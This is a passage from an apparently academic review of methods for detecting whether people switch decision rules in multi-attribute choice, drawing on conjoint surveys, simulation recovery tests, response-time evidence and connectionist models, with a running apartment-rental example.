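A second remedy is to use runs of choices made under the same rule. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) deals with a similar problem, in which the researcher doesn't know which options each person considered. It proves that three or more choices from the same hidden set are enough to work out how common each set is and how people choose from it. By the same reasoning, if a renter keeps one rule for at least three choices at a time, the researcher can use those choices to work out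 the error rates as well as the shares of the two rules.

Both remedies can fail if the model describes errors wrongly. Scheibehenne and colleagues assume that a person errs equally often on every trial, while in the Bradley-Terry model errors are more common when the options are close in value. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) combines both assumptions in a mixture model, in which people who follow a simple rule err at a constant rate and people who compare payoffs err less often when the difference is larger.

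Choosing the wrong one of these assumptions can make a person appear to switch rules when they don't. Suppose a renter always weighs everything, with β = 1. If the flat favored by the lexicographic rule is worth 0.4 points less in total, the renter will still take it about 40% of the time. A researcher who assumes a constant error rate of 10% would conclude that the renter used the lexicographic rule for 38% of the choices. Adding easy pairs would make this worse, because the renter would make few mistakes on them and the low error rate would seem correct. The extra pairs therefore need to be about as close in value as the conflict trials.

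### Rules missing from the list

As in Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments, a person who uses a rule missing from the list of candidates can look like someone using a listed rule carelessly. The list also mattered in an experiment by Hilbig and Moshagen, in which people chose between two products that four experts had each approved or rejected. People knew how reliable each expert was. When the candidates were weighted addition, tallying and take-the-best, weighted addition fitted best. *Centaur* (2024), a paper about a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, reports a search for better candidates. An AI system suggested counting the approvals and letting the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted better than all three original rules, with an AIC of 181.7 (AIC measures misfit and adds a penalty for complexity). A weighted average of tallying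 and take-the-best fitted far better still, with an AIC of 71.7, and did about as well as the language model itself.

*Centaur* concludes that people in this experiment combined simple rules and did not use weighted addition, but the two descriptions may be equivalent. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) studies the same experiment and writes take-the-best as a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, as Şimşek's yes-or-no case allows. Tallying is also a weighted sum, with four equal weights. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, so a person who follows the average is still using weighted addition, but with different weights from those the researcher supplied. Binz and colleagues' automated search for improvements on the three original rules repeatedly led to models that give the most reliable expert extra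 weight.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* takes this idea further. It describes AutoCog, an AI system that proposes decision rules, runs experiments to compare them and revises the losers. After ten online experiments with 250 people in total, the best model was a weighted sum in which each weight is the expert's stated reliability raised to a power:

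weight = reliability<sup>γ</sup>

When γ is 0, all the weights are equal and the person is tallying. When γ is 1, the person uses the stated reliabilities as weights. For experts who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, a γ of 5 gives weights of about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. The first weight is larger than the other three combined, so the person makes the same choices as someone using take-the-best. One adjustable number therefore covers all three rules, and people can differ in it without anyone switching rules.

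AutoCog also tested a mixture model, in which people draw either take-the-best or a flexible weighted sum for each choice. In predicting how often people chose each option, the mixture had an average squared error of 0.048, compared with 0.010 for the weighted sum alone. This isn't strong evidence against switching between rules. The mixture includes the weighted sum as a special case, so with the right settings it should predict about as well. AutoCog didn't fit the models' settings to people's choices, so poor settings may explain the mixture's larger error. The scores also come from whole groups, so they can't show whether any individual changed rules.

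Sometimes the missing element is how people value the scores. When AutoCog let the experts give ratings on a numerical scale instead of a yes or no, its best model was a weighted sum in which each extra point matters less as the rating rises. In a follow-up experiment, people chose between a one-point lead near the bottom of the scale and a one-point lead near the top, and they took the lead near the bottom 58% of the time. Someone who values ratings this way will often prefer several moderate advantages to one very large one. If the researcher's weighted-addition model treats every point as equal, that person may appear to be tallying.

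Adding rules to the list only partly solves the problem, because with enough rules, one will match almost any sequence of choices by chance. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this strategy sprawl and use the Bayes factor to limit it. When they added tallying to the two rules in their analysis of Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, the two-rule list described most people better. But the experiment wasn't good at detecting tallying. Even a person who tallied perfectly would have produced evidence of only 8 to 1 or 15 to 1 for the longer list, depending on the group.

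A Bayes factor also compares only the models in the analysis, and the best of them may still fit poorly. Scheibehenne and colleagues therefore use the fitted models to generate new choices and check how often these match the real ones. If no model matches more than 60% of a renter's choices, the renter is probably using a rule that the analysis doesn't include.

### Tests on simulated people

Before using any of these methods on real choices, a researcher can run a recovery test, which applies the method to simulated choices made with a known rule. The researcher simulates people with a chosen rule, weights and error rate, has them choose from the same options as the real participants, then checks whether the analysis finds the right rule.

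In the ten-choice example, about 7% of people who always use the lexicographic rule, with a 10% error rate, would choose the lexicographic flat seven times or fewer and could pass for people who mix rules. About 15% of people who use the rule for only 75% of their choices, with the same error rate, would choose the lexicographic flat at least nine times and could pass for people who never switch. Ten conflict trials are therefore enough to distinguish a consistent user of one rule from a consistent user of the other, but not to show reliably that somebody switched.

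Scheibehenne and colleagues ran a larger test with 80 choices, in which knowing one rule's prediction gave no information about the other's. The table shows how strongly the analysis favoured the correct answer.

| Simulated person | No errors | A quarter of choices go against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses one rule | 40 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Uses each rule half the time | More than 1,000,000 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
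| Same, with 160 choices | Not reported | 84 to 1 |

Errors weaken the evidence greatly, but more choices can make up for this. The test also shows that mixing is easier to establish than consistency. With 80 choices, even a perfectly consistent person can't produce evidence of consistency stronger than 40 to 1, because a mixture that almost always draws the same rule predicts nearly the same choices.

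People make more errors under time pressure, so a researcher who collects the same number of choices with and without a deadline will have weaker evidence about the rule people use under the deadline, where a change of rule is most likely. Collecting more choices under the deadline would be better, provided that people don't get tired or change rules as they practise.

A recovery test usually assumes that the true rule is on the list, the assumption most likely to be wrong with real people. AutoCog's tests are harder because the system starts with two rules and has to discover a third. When the simulated choices contained no errors, the best rule it found made almost the same predictions as the true one. When a quarter or more of the choices contained errors, its results got worse, and at high error rates it increasingly favoured models in which people mostly guess. It also took four times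 as many rounds to find models that behaved like unusual rules, such as choosing against the majority of experts. A researcher with a fixed list can run a simpler version of this test by simulating people who use an unlisted rule and checking whether the analysis strongly favours a wrong answer.

### Choice sets that separate the rules

Choosing the options well can improve the estimates more than using a better model. AutoCog designs each experiment around pairs of options for which its two leading theories predict opposite choices, and it simulates both theories first to check that they disagree. With two options, however, a single choice can only divide the rules into two groups.

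Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Identifying Behavioral Types*. A researcher who knows only how often people chose each option from one set can work out how common each type of chooser is only if every type can be matched with a different option that it might choose. Three rules therefore require at least three options. The result also applies to one person whose state changes over time, such as a renter who changes rules. Kops and colleagues show that observing choices on several occasions makes the types easier to identify, so an experiment that offers options in pairs can still separate three rules if it includes several kinds of pair.

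One choice among four flats can separate three rules and also check for errors. The weights are again 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for rent and 0.2 for light.

| | Safety | Rent | Light | Weighted total | Unweighted total | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 13 | Someone using the lexicographic rule |
| Flat D | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.7 | 18 | Someone using weighted addition |
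| Flat E | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.2 | 21 | Someone adding scores without weights |
| Flat F | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 19 | Nobody, except by mistake |

Flat F is no safer than E and worse on rent and light, so none of the three rules leads to it. If a renter takes flats like F in 4% of such choices, and mistakes are spread evenly over the three flats that their rule doesn't favour, then they make a mistake about 12% of the time. The researcher no longer has to guess the error rate, but mistakes may not be spread evenly. A hurried person could easily confuse F with E, which it closely resembles, and hardly ever with C.

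Adding options to a set can itself lead people to eliminate some of them before weighing the rest. A researcher who wants to know how people choose between two flats may therefore do better to offer several kinds of pairs than larger sets, even though each choice then gives less information.

To use any such set, the researcher must also know the person's weights. If rent and light keep their 3-to-2 ratio, weighted addition leads to flat D only when the safety weight is between about 0.43 and 0.77. A renter who weighs everything carefully but gives safety a weight of 0.4 would take flat E, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the renter had ignored the weights. When researchers have to estimate the weights and the rule from the same choices, as in Banavar and Bansak's study, they need a wide range of flats, so that no single set of weights would produce the same choices as another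 rule across all of them.

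## Survey experiments in which the same people face different tasks

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, surveys can show how people decide when they use their own values. In a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between products, candidates or policies whose attributes the researcher varies at random. Because each person makes many choices, the researcher can look for signs that people decide differently when the choices get harder or the subject changes.

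### Orange juice and a measure of difficulty

In *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* (1997), Swait and Adamowicz analysed 3,942 choices of frozen orange juice by 280 regular grocery shoppers. Each shopper received 16 sets of three or four options. The juices varied in brand, grade, sweetness, pack size and price. One option was always a cheap, sweetened, grade C juice, and some sets also let the shopper buy nothing.

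Swait and Adamowicz measured the difficulty of each choice by its entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability that a shopper takes option *i*. Entropy is low when one option is clearly best and high when several are about equally attractive. For flats A and B, where a person with β = 1 takes A about 9% of the time, it is 0.30. Two equally attractive flats have an entropy of 0.69, and four have 1.39. A shopper's load at any point in the survey is the sum of the entropies of their earlier choices.

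Swait and Adamowicz predicted the probabilities before knowing anyone's tastes, so they gave every attribute equal weight and assumed, for example, that people prefer lower prices. This is a crude guide to how difficult a choice is for someone who cares mainly about one attribute. A renter who cares only about safety can easily choose the safer of two flats, even if their totals are equal.

The model has three hidden states. In each state, shoppers add up weighted attributes, with some random error, but the weights differ. The probability of being in each state depends on the entropy of the current choice and the load so far. Three states fitted better than one (AIC 7,290 compared with 7,473) and slightly better than four. The table shows how much each change adds to the value of a Minute Maid juice. Shoppers pick an option about 2.7 times as often as another whose value is one point lower.

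| Change | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened instead of sweetened | 11.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Grade A instead of grade C | 1.7 | −1.4 | 2.7 |
| $1.30 instead of $1.60 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Single unit instead of a pack of four | 0.6 | −2.9 | 1.7 |

In state 1, sweetness almost entirely determines the choice, because a sweetened juice loses 11.4 points and improvements in grade, price and pack size together add back only 4.4. In state 3, a lower price and a preferred pack size can make up for a lower grade. Swait and Adamowicz interpret state 3 as compensatory and the other two states as simplified rules. In their account, shoppers move from state 3 towards state 1 as load builds up, and also as choices become harder beyond an entropy of about 0.6. The inferred tastes therefore shift during the survey from avoiding generic brands towards avoiding sweetened juice.

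This is a change in the estimated weights. Calling it a change of decision rule is an interpretation, because in the model shoppers in every state add up weighted attributes. In the published version, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, Swait and Adamowicz (2001) describe their approach as working "within a maintained compensatory framework". The steep weights in state 1 could come from shoppers who reject sweetened juice without reading further, or from shoppers who read everything and strongly dislike it.

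State 2 is even harder to interpret, because several of its weights are very large and have even larger margins of error, which means the model couldn't estimate them. Swait and Adamowicz treat the state as a rule that ignores most attributes, since most of its weights aren't statistically significant. But failing to estimate a weight doesn't show that shoppers ignored the attribute.

The direction of the change is uncertain too. The formula and coefficients printed in the 1997 paper imply that load moves shoppers towards state 3, the opposite of what the text and graphs describe, so the paper probably contains a sign error. Whichever direction is right, the coefficients imply a shift of about 14 percentage points by the middle of the survey and almost none by the last choice, whereas an effect caused by fatigue should have kept growing.

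The states may also partly reflect different kinds of shopper. The model gives everyone in a state the same weights and treats one shopper's 16 choices as if they came from 16 people. In state 3, shoppers prefer the sweetened versions of two brands, which looks more like a different taste than a different decision rule. Fixed differences between shoppers wouldn't make the states depend on load, since everyone faced a similar load. But treating the choices as independent makes that dependence look more certain than it is.

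Changes in choice consistency could also explain some of the pattern. In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (1999), Swait and Adamowicz applied the entropy measure to ten data sets, this time assuming that difficulty affects random error but not tastes, and found a statistically significant effect in eight. In one set of orange juice choices, consistency was lowest at an entropy of about 0.54, and the curve in the three-state model turns at almost the same point, 0.57. They warn that researchers can mistake differences in error for differences in taste, and vice versa.

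Extra error can't explain everything, because it would shrink all the weights by the same proportion, and sweetness matters far more relative to grade in state 1 than in state 3. But neither model lets both tastes and error vary with difficulty. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* (2012) reports that complexity and decision time affected error, decision strategy and the estimated values of the options.

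### The same people in three political domains

Banavar and Bansak analyse each person separately, which makes their study a more direct test of whether individuals change decision rules. They surveyed 1,964 US adults in July 2024 and another 1,798 in January 2025. Each person made 30 choices in each of three domains: which of two immigrants to admit, which of two Senate primary candidates to vote for, and which of two climate policy packages the country should adopt. Every attribute had only two possible values. For example, a candidate was either in their 50s or in their 70s.

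For each person and domain, a mixture model estimated the attribute weights, the preferred value of each attribute, and how well each of four procedures fitted the choices: weighted addition, tallying, take-the-best (the lexicographic rule) and guessing. In the first survey, about half the people saw pairs that differed on all six attributes, and the rest saw pairs with one to three tied attributes. The table averages the results over the three domains.

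| | No ties | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| People | 960 | 1,004 |
| Take-the-best | 53.7% | 44.6% |
| Weighted addition | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Tallying | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Guessing | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Not the same rule in all three domains | 66.6% | 76.2% |

Take-the-best was the most common classification in every domain. The figures for tallying probably include some people who guessed, because the model classified most simulated coin-flippers as tallying. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain why take-the-best was so common, since respondents saw the domains in random order and Banavar and Bansak found no systematic move towards take-the-best or guessing in the last domain they saw.

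Perceived difficulty doesn't explain it either. Take-the-best was slightly more common among people who found the subject less complicated, the opposite of what we would expect if people use shortcuts to save effort. This association was significant in only 4 of 12 tests, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

Banavar and Bansak conclude that people adapt their decision rule to the domain. Two-thirds of people without ties, and three-quarters of those with ties, were not assigned the same rule in all three domains. A little over a tenth were assigned a different rule in each. An earlier version of the paper, *Classifying strategy use in multi-attribute subjective choice*, put the share who used different rules at about 60%.

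However, the weights people give to different concerns may also be more unequal in one domain than in another. A voter may have one overriding concern about climate policy and several moderate concerns about immigration. Even if this voter weighs every concern in both domains, the model could classify them as using take-the-best for climate and weighted addition for immigration.

Classification errors inflate the figures further. In simulations where 10% of choices contained errors, the model correctly identified take-the-best and tallying 89% of the time, but weighted addition only about 72% of the time. Someone who used weighted addition in all three domains would therefore have only about a 37% chance (0.72<sup>3</sup>) of getting the correct label in all three. Given the mix of rules in the table, about 40% of people would appear to change rules even if nobody did, and more than half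 would if 20% of choices contained errors.

The real error rate probably lies between these two. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint studies and asked people one of the questions twice, a few moments apart. People gave the same answer about 77% of the time. If τ is the probability that an answer doesn't match the person's preference, then

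P(same answer twice) = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

and τ is about 13%. At that rate, roughly 45% of people in Banavar and Bansak's survey would appear to change rules without doing so. The observed figures are higher, so some people probably did decide differently in different domains, but misclassification could account for more than half of the apparent switching. The calculation is only approximate. Some of the changed answers in Clayton and colleagues' surveys may themselves come from people who used a different rule the second time.

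### Random changes to the survey

Randomised changes to the survey are better evidence than differences between domains, because the groups facing different tasks have the same values on average. Allowing ties reduced the share for take-the-best by 9 percentage points and increased the share for weighted addition by 10. Banavar and Bansak suggest that ties make take-the-best less attractive. A person using it needs to check only one attribute when there are no ties, but may have to check four when there are three ties.

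But ties also make some people's decision rules easier to identify. Suppose a renter weighs six yes-or-no attributes, with a weight of 0.6 for safety and 0.08 for each of the others. Without ties, exactly one flat in every pair is safe, and the renter always takes it because the other five weights add up to only 0.4. Someone using take-the-best, a lexicographic rule, would make the same choices. When both flats are safe, the renter takes the one with more of the other good points, whereas someone using take-the-best goes by the second most important attribute alone. Ties could therefore change the renter's classification from take-the-best to weighted addition without changing how the renter decides.

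Ties have the opposite effect for people with more even weights. In Banavar and Bansak's error-free simulations, the model identified such people as using weighted addition 93% of the time without ties but only 69% with them. If everyone who weighed the attributes had weights like these, and ties didn't affect how anyone decided, the share for weighted addition should have fallen from 30% to about 22%, but it rose to 40%. This suggests a real change in behaviour, unless many people resemble the renter with one dominant concern.

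The second survey largely avoids this problem. It had no ties, but 887 of the 1,798 people also rated each option from 1 to 7 before choosing. The two groups saw the same kinds of pairs, so their choices were equally informative about the rules, apart from any difference in errors. In all three domains, take-the-best was less common in the group that gave ratings. One plausible reason is that people who have just rated two options have already mostly weighed them.

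Some people in the rating group seem to have moved to weighted addition or tallying, and others to guessing, although these increases weren't significant in every domain. Extra errors may explain part of the fall in take-the-best, since the model is worse at detecting the rule when people make more mistakes. Rating the options might also have changed people's weights by leading them to care about attributes they would otherwise have overlooked.

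Both changes made the survey more demanding, yet both reduced the use of take-the-best. Extra demands sometimes discourage shortcuts, either by making them harder to use, as ties do, or by requiring people to evaluate the options anyway, as ratings do.

### Steep weights and response times

Banavar and Bansak acknowledge that their model can't distinguish take-the-best from weighted addition with very unequal weights. When they simulated people whose top attribute always outweighed the rest, the model classified them with high confidence as using take-the-best. They consider this arguably desirable, because the label describes the choices correctly. They also ask how weighing attributes that never change the outcome really differs from not looking at them.

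The difference doesn't affect predictions of more choices of the same kind, but it matters to a preference learner as soon as the options or conditions change, as it did with flats A and B. One of the tests suggested for those flats is impossible when attributes have only two values, because the researcher can't make the less safe flat any better than "good" on everything else.

Banavar and Bansak respond to this problem mainly with evidence from response times. People classified as using weighted addition took the longest, followed by those classified as tallying, then using take-the-best, then guessing. Ties slowed only the take-the-best group, as expected if its members had to move on to a second or third attribute. Banavar and Bansak also argue that if this group included many slower people with steep weights, its response times should form two clusters, but they form only one.

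The argument about clusters is weak, because two overlapping groups form a single cluster unless their averages are far apart. If the groups are equally large and have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, a second peak appears only when the averages differ by more than two standard deviations. The effect of ties is more persuasive, but it could also occur if people weigh every attribute and give one much more weight than the others. When that attribute is tied, the two options are nearly equal in value, so choosing between them may take longer.

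### What mixed rules do to population averages

Political scientists usually summarise a conjoint experiment with the average marginal component effect. This is how much more often people choose an option when one of its attributes has one value instead of another, averaged over people and over the other attributes. For safety, it is

effect of safety = P(choose a flat | safe) − P(choose a flat | unsafe)

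Suppose that every pair of flats differs on safety, rent and light, and that each renter looks at only one attribute. Half look at safety, 30% at rent and 20% at light. Everyone in the first group chooses the safe flat, as do half of the others on average, so the safe flat gets 75% of choices and the unsafe one 25%. The effect of safety is the difference, 50 percentage points. The effects of rent and light are 30 and 20 points by the same calculation. No renter in this population considers more than one attribute, although these averages look like the weights of a typical renter who balances all three. The averages would be the same if each renter picked one attribute at random for every choice, as Atun and colleagues describe, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

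Banavar and Bansak's estimates resemble the first of these populations. For several attributes, many people gave the attribute almost no weight, while a sizeable minority gave it a great deal. The split is partly a product of the survey's design. When options never tie on an attribute, the choices of someone using take-the-best reveal nothing about their second most important attribute. The split was less sharp when ties were possible. When Banavar and Bansak asked people directly how much weight they had given each attribute, the answers didn't show the same split. People may not know how they decide, or they may care about attributes that never affected their choices.

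A mixture of rules could also explain some puzzling averages. Surveys often find that people prefer refugees to economic migrants, and also prefer migrants with more economic skills. Each person may be balancing humanitarian and economic concerns, or some people may decide entirely on humanitarian grounds and others entirely on skills. Banavar and Bansak think their results favour the second explanation. Widespread use of take-the-best would also help explain why conjoint results often change little when researchers add attributes, because someone who looks at only one attribute ignores the extra ones.

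*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik 2022) shows that an average effect can have the opposite sign to most people's preference. Suppose 60% of renters slightly prefer a top-floor flat but choose on safety alone, while 40% prefer the ground floor and choose on that alone. If each pair contains one top-floor and one ground-floor flat, the ground floor has a positive average effect of 40 percentage points, although most renters prefer the top floor.

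The average is still a correct summary of how often people choose each kind of flat in that survey. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes between using these experiments to describe preferences and to estimate causal effects. A landlord who wants to know which flats will attract tenants may need only the effects, but an assistant choosing a flat for one renter needs that renter's preferences.

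Averages can also change with the task even when nobody's values change. Suppose all renters give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to yes-or-no versions of safety, rent and light, and toss a coin when two totals are equal. Rent then has an effect of 25 points among those who weigh everything and zero among those who use the lexicographic rule. The average effect of rent is 11.5 points if 54% of renters use the lexicographic rule, and about 13.8 points if 45% do. A researcher comparing two such surveys would conclude that rent had become a fifth more important.

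Random errors are easier to correct. Clayton and colleagues show that if errors are unrelated to preferences,

observed effect = (1 − 2τ) × true effect

When τ is 13%, every effect shrinks by about a quarter, but the ratio between the effects of safety and rent stays the same. A researcher who has estimated τ from repeated questions can recover the true effects by dividing the measured ones by 1 − 2τ. Clayton and colleagues found that τ hardly varied with how complex or how similar the options were. This is hard to reconcile with Swait and Adamowicz's results on error, but it makes a single correction more defensible. Dividing every effect by the same number can't undo a change of decision rule, because such a change alters the ratio between the effects.

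## Response times, information search and the case against switching

Most of the experiments so far treat a person who weighs everything when they have time, but goes by safety when rushed, as having changed their decision rule. Some psychologists think this person has only one way of deciding and has adjusted it. *Toolbox or adjustable spanner* (2016) compares the first view to picking a different tool from a toolbox for each job, and the second to changing the width of a single spanner's jaws. Choices alone rarely show which view is right, so researchers also look at how long people take, what they read and how their brains respond.

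### Why one mechanism might be enough

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, argue against switching on the grounds that researchers can't observe a decision rule directly and have to infer it from what people read, what they choose and how long they take. Suppose a machine always picks the option with the highest expected value but receives information about only the most important attribute. Its choices will match those of the lexicographic rule, although its own rule hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, the students who opened half as many boxes under Payne and colleagues' 15-second deadline may still have weighed whatever they had read. Glöckner and Betsch doubt that people combine information in different ways, although they accept that the way people search for it varies.

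Proposing a single mechanism only partly avoids the problem of explaining how people decide which rule to use. In Glöckner and Betsch's account, people still choose between ways of searching, and Bröder and Newell point out that a theory with an adjustable mechanism is incomplete until it explains how people adjust that mechanism.

### A threshold that moves

Lee and Cummins proposed one such mechanism in *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004). A person looks at the attributes one at a time, starting with the most important, and keeps a running total of the evidence. They stop as soon as one option leads by a set amount, called the threshold. If they run out of attributes first, they take whichever option is ahead. *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) treats the threshold as the level of confidence that a person wants before deciding. For the two flats,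 with the usual weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total develops like this:

| Attribute read | Evidence it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 for A | 0.5 for A |
| Rent | 1.8 for B | 1.3 for B |
| Light | 1.0 for B | 2.3 for B |

A renter with a threshold of 0.4 stops after reading about safety and takes flat A. With a threshold of 1, they also read about the rent and take B without reading about the light. With a threshold of 3, they read everything and take B. A threshold close to zero always gives the same choices as the lexicographic rule, and a threshold too high to reach gives the same choices as weighted addition. A deadline could therefore make someone who weighs the attributes look like someone with a strict priority just by lowering their threshold.

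Between these extremes, the theory's predictions differ from those of a pair of separate rules. The renter with a threshold of 0.4 takes the safer flat when it leads by one point on safety, but reads on when it leads by only half a point, which is worth 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that people read less when the first attributes are more decisive. It also predicts that people who stop early decide faster than people who read on, and faster than they themselves do when they read more.

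Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, tested the theory on 47 students, who learned from feedback to judge which of two women was more likely to belong to a secret society, using six items of clothing as clues. Each student then made 20 choices from written descriptions and 20 from pictures. In every choice, take-the-best and weighing the clues favoured different women. Twelve students consistently used take-the-best, eight consistently weighed the clues, and nine used one strategy with words and the other with pictures. The remaining 18 weren't consistent. Of the nine who changed, five used take-the-best for words and four used it for pictures, so the format didn't shift them all in the same direction.

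A model that gave people a low or a high threshold, separately for words and pictures, matched 87% of the choices. With one threshold per person for both formats, the figure was 70%, and applying either rule to everyone matched only about half. Newell and colleagues preferred the movable threshold even after a penalty for its complexity. But they didn't compare it with a model in which people switch between take-the-best and weighing, and in this experiment that model would have made the same predictions. On the scale that Lee and Cummins use, a clue that is right with probability *v* adds

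evidence = ln(*v* / (1 − *v*))

The best clue was right 97% of the time, so it added about 3.5 to the running total, which never got that high again on the test pairs. People with a threshold below 3.5 therefore chose as take-the-best would, while those with a higher threshold weighed all the clues.

The same calculation may explain why some of the students answered inconsistently. On four of the five kinds of test pair, the total evidence ended within 0.04 of zero. A student who weighed all six clues perfectly would have had almost no reason to prefer either woman, so could easily have answered differently each time the pair came up.

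In their review, Bröder and Newell conclude that the data then available couldn't show whether people change rules or thresholds, because researchers can reinterpret any apparent change in one as a change in the other.

### A network that settles

Glöckner and Betsch's mechanism processes all the information at once. Each option and each clue is a node in a network, with an activation between −1 and 1. A source node, fixed at 1, activates each clue according to its reliability. A clue has a positive link to an option it favours and a negative link to an option it counts against. Options have negative links to each other because the person can choose only one. The links between clues and options work in both directions, so options also affect clues.

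Every other node starts at zero. At each step, node *i* receives

input<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>j</sub>

where a<sub>j</sub> is the activation of node *j* and w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the link. Its own activation then becomes

a<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = a<sub>i</sub>(t)(1 − decay) + input<sub>i</sub> × (1 − a<sub>i</sub>(t))

when the input is positive. When the input is negative, the last bracket is (a<sub>i</sub>(t) + 1), which keeps the activation above −1. The steps repeat until the activations stop changing, and the person chooses the option with the higher one. The name for this process is parallel constraint satisfaction.

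*What is adaptive about adaptive decision making* (2014) gives a full specification of the model, which Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive*, apply to choices between shares. The decay is 0.1, the link between the options is −0.2 and the links between clues and options are 0.01 or −0.01. The link from the source to a clue with reliability *v* is

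w = (*v* − 0.5)<sup>P</sup>

where P is a number that can differ between people.

Suppose P is 1.9, and an expert who is right 80% of the time favours share A while one who is right 70% of the time favours share B. Without feedback from the options, the experts' nodes would settle at 0.50 and 0.32. With feedback, A settles at 0.51 and B at −0.51, the first expert's node rises to 0.53 and the second's falls to 0.27. Feedback therefore reduces the influence of the expert who disagrees with the winning option by about a sixth.

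A higher P makes the network less compensatory, much as a higher power γ did in AutoCog's weighted sum. For four experts who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, a P of 1 gives activations of 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50 before any feedback, so the last three together outweigh the first. A P of 3 gives 0.39, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01, so the first expert outweighs the other three combined, and the network makes the same choices as take-the-best.

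This theory and take-the-best make different predictions about response times. Under take-the-best, clues ranked below the deciding one shouldn't affect how quickly a person decides. The network settles faster when the clues agree, even if there are more of them. Glöckner and Betsch report that people took longer and felt less confident when the clues were less consistent, although take-the-best needed the same number of steps. Atun and colleagues describe a later finding by the same pair that extra information can shorten response times if it fits with the rest.

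The network also predicts that people will change how reliable they think the clues are while they decide. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, contrast this with simple heuristics, under which a clue's perceived reliability stays fixed. People rated the reliability of several clues, and their ratings had changed when they rated the clues again after thinking about how they would decide which of two cities was larger. If values shift in the same way, a renter who has just chosen the safer flat may overstate how much they care about safety, so an app that asks about priorities straight after a choice could get a biased answer.

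Forst and Glöckner tested whether people change their rule when they take more care. They asked 67 people to choose between shares quickly and intuitively, and 61 to take their time and reflect. The reflective group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice and the intuitive group 5.6. Using choices, times and confidence ratings together, they found that the network best described 59% of people, weighted addition 28%, and tallying or take-the-best 13%. The mix of rules didn't differ reliably between the groups. For example, take-the-best accounted for 9% of the intuitive group and 11% of the reflective one.

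The result is some evidence against the idea that people in a hurry resort to one-reason decisions, but it doesn't rule out a change in how strongly they favour the best expert. The researchers fitted P separately for many participants, so someone classed as using the network could still make the same choices as take-the-best. P averaged 1.70 in the intuitive group and 1.97 in the reflective one, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. An instruction to be quick also puts people under less time pressure than a deadline does.

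The network's lead over weighted addition is less impressive than it looks. Every model matched more than 80% of choices, so the times and confidence ratings strongly influenced the classification. Forst and Glöckner assumed that a person who uses weighted addition takes the same time over every pair, because the number of steps is the same. But comparing two nearly equal totals could easily take longer than comparing two very different ones. They also acknowledge that they left out models based on an evidence threshold, which might have explained the times as well.

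### Choices that only appear to weigh everything

Atun and colleagues simulated choices between job candidates with three attributes, scored from 1 to 9 and weighted 3, 2 and 1. Some simulated people added up all the weighted scores, while others looked at only one attribute per choice, picked at random with more important attributes more likely to be picked. A standard regression recovered almost the same weights from both groups. Choices alone can therefore lead researchers to mistake a shortcut for a strict priority or for careful weighing.

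Accuracy is one way to tell the difference. With three attributes, a one-attribute chooser picks the better candidate only 73% of the time, well below what real people manage. But if the chooser tries another attribute whenever the candidates are less than three points apart on the first one picked, accuracy rises to 83%, which closes most of the gap. When Atun and colleagues applied the usual classification to these simulated choosers, it labelled 85% of them as weighers, although none ever added up two attributes.

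Response times offer a better test. Consider two pairs of candidates with the same weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| | First pair, A | First pair, B | Second pair, A | Second pair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Attribute 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Attribute 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

People generally decide faster when the difference they are judging is larger. Each attribute differs by four or six points in the first pair, but by two points or nothing in the second, so someone who looks at only one attribute should be slower on the second pair. Someone who weighs all the attributes is judging a lead of a third of a point in both pairs and should take equally long on each.

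The two pairs differ in what Atun and colleagues call polarisation, the distance between A's largest lead and A's largest deficit. In the first pair, A's leads are 6, −6 and −4, so polarisation is 12. In the second pair it is 4. In their simulations with three attributes, the correlation between polarisation and response time was −0.18 for one-attribute choosers and 0.01 for weighers.

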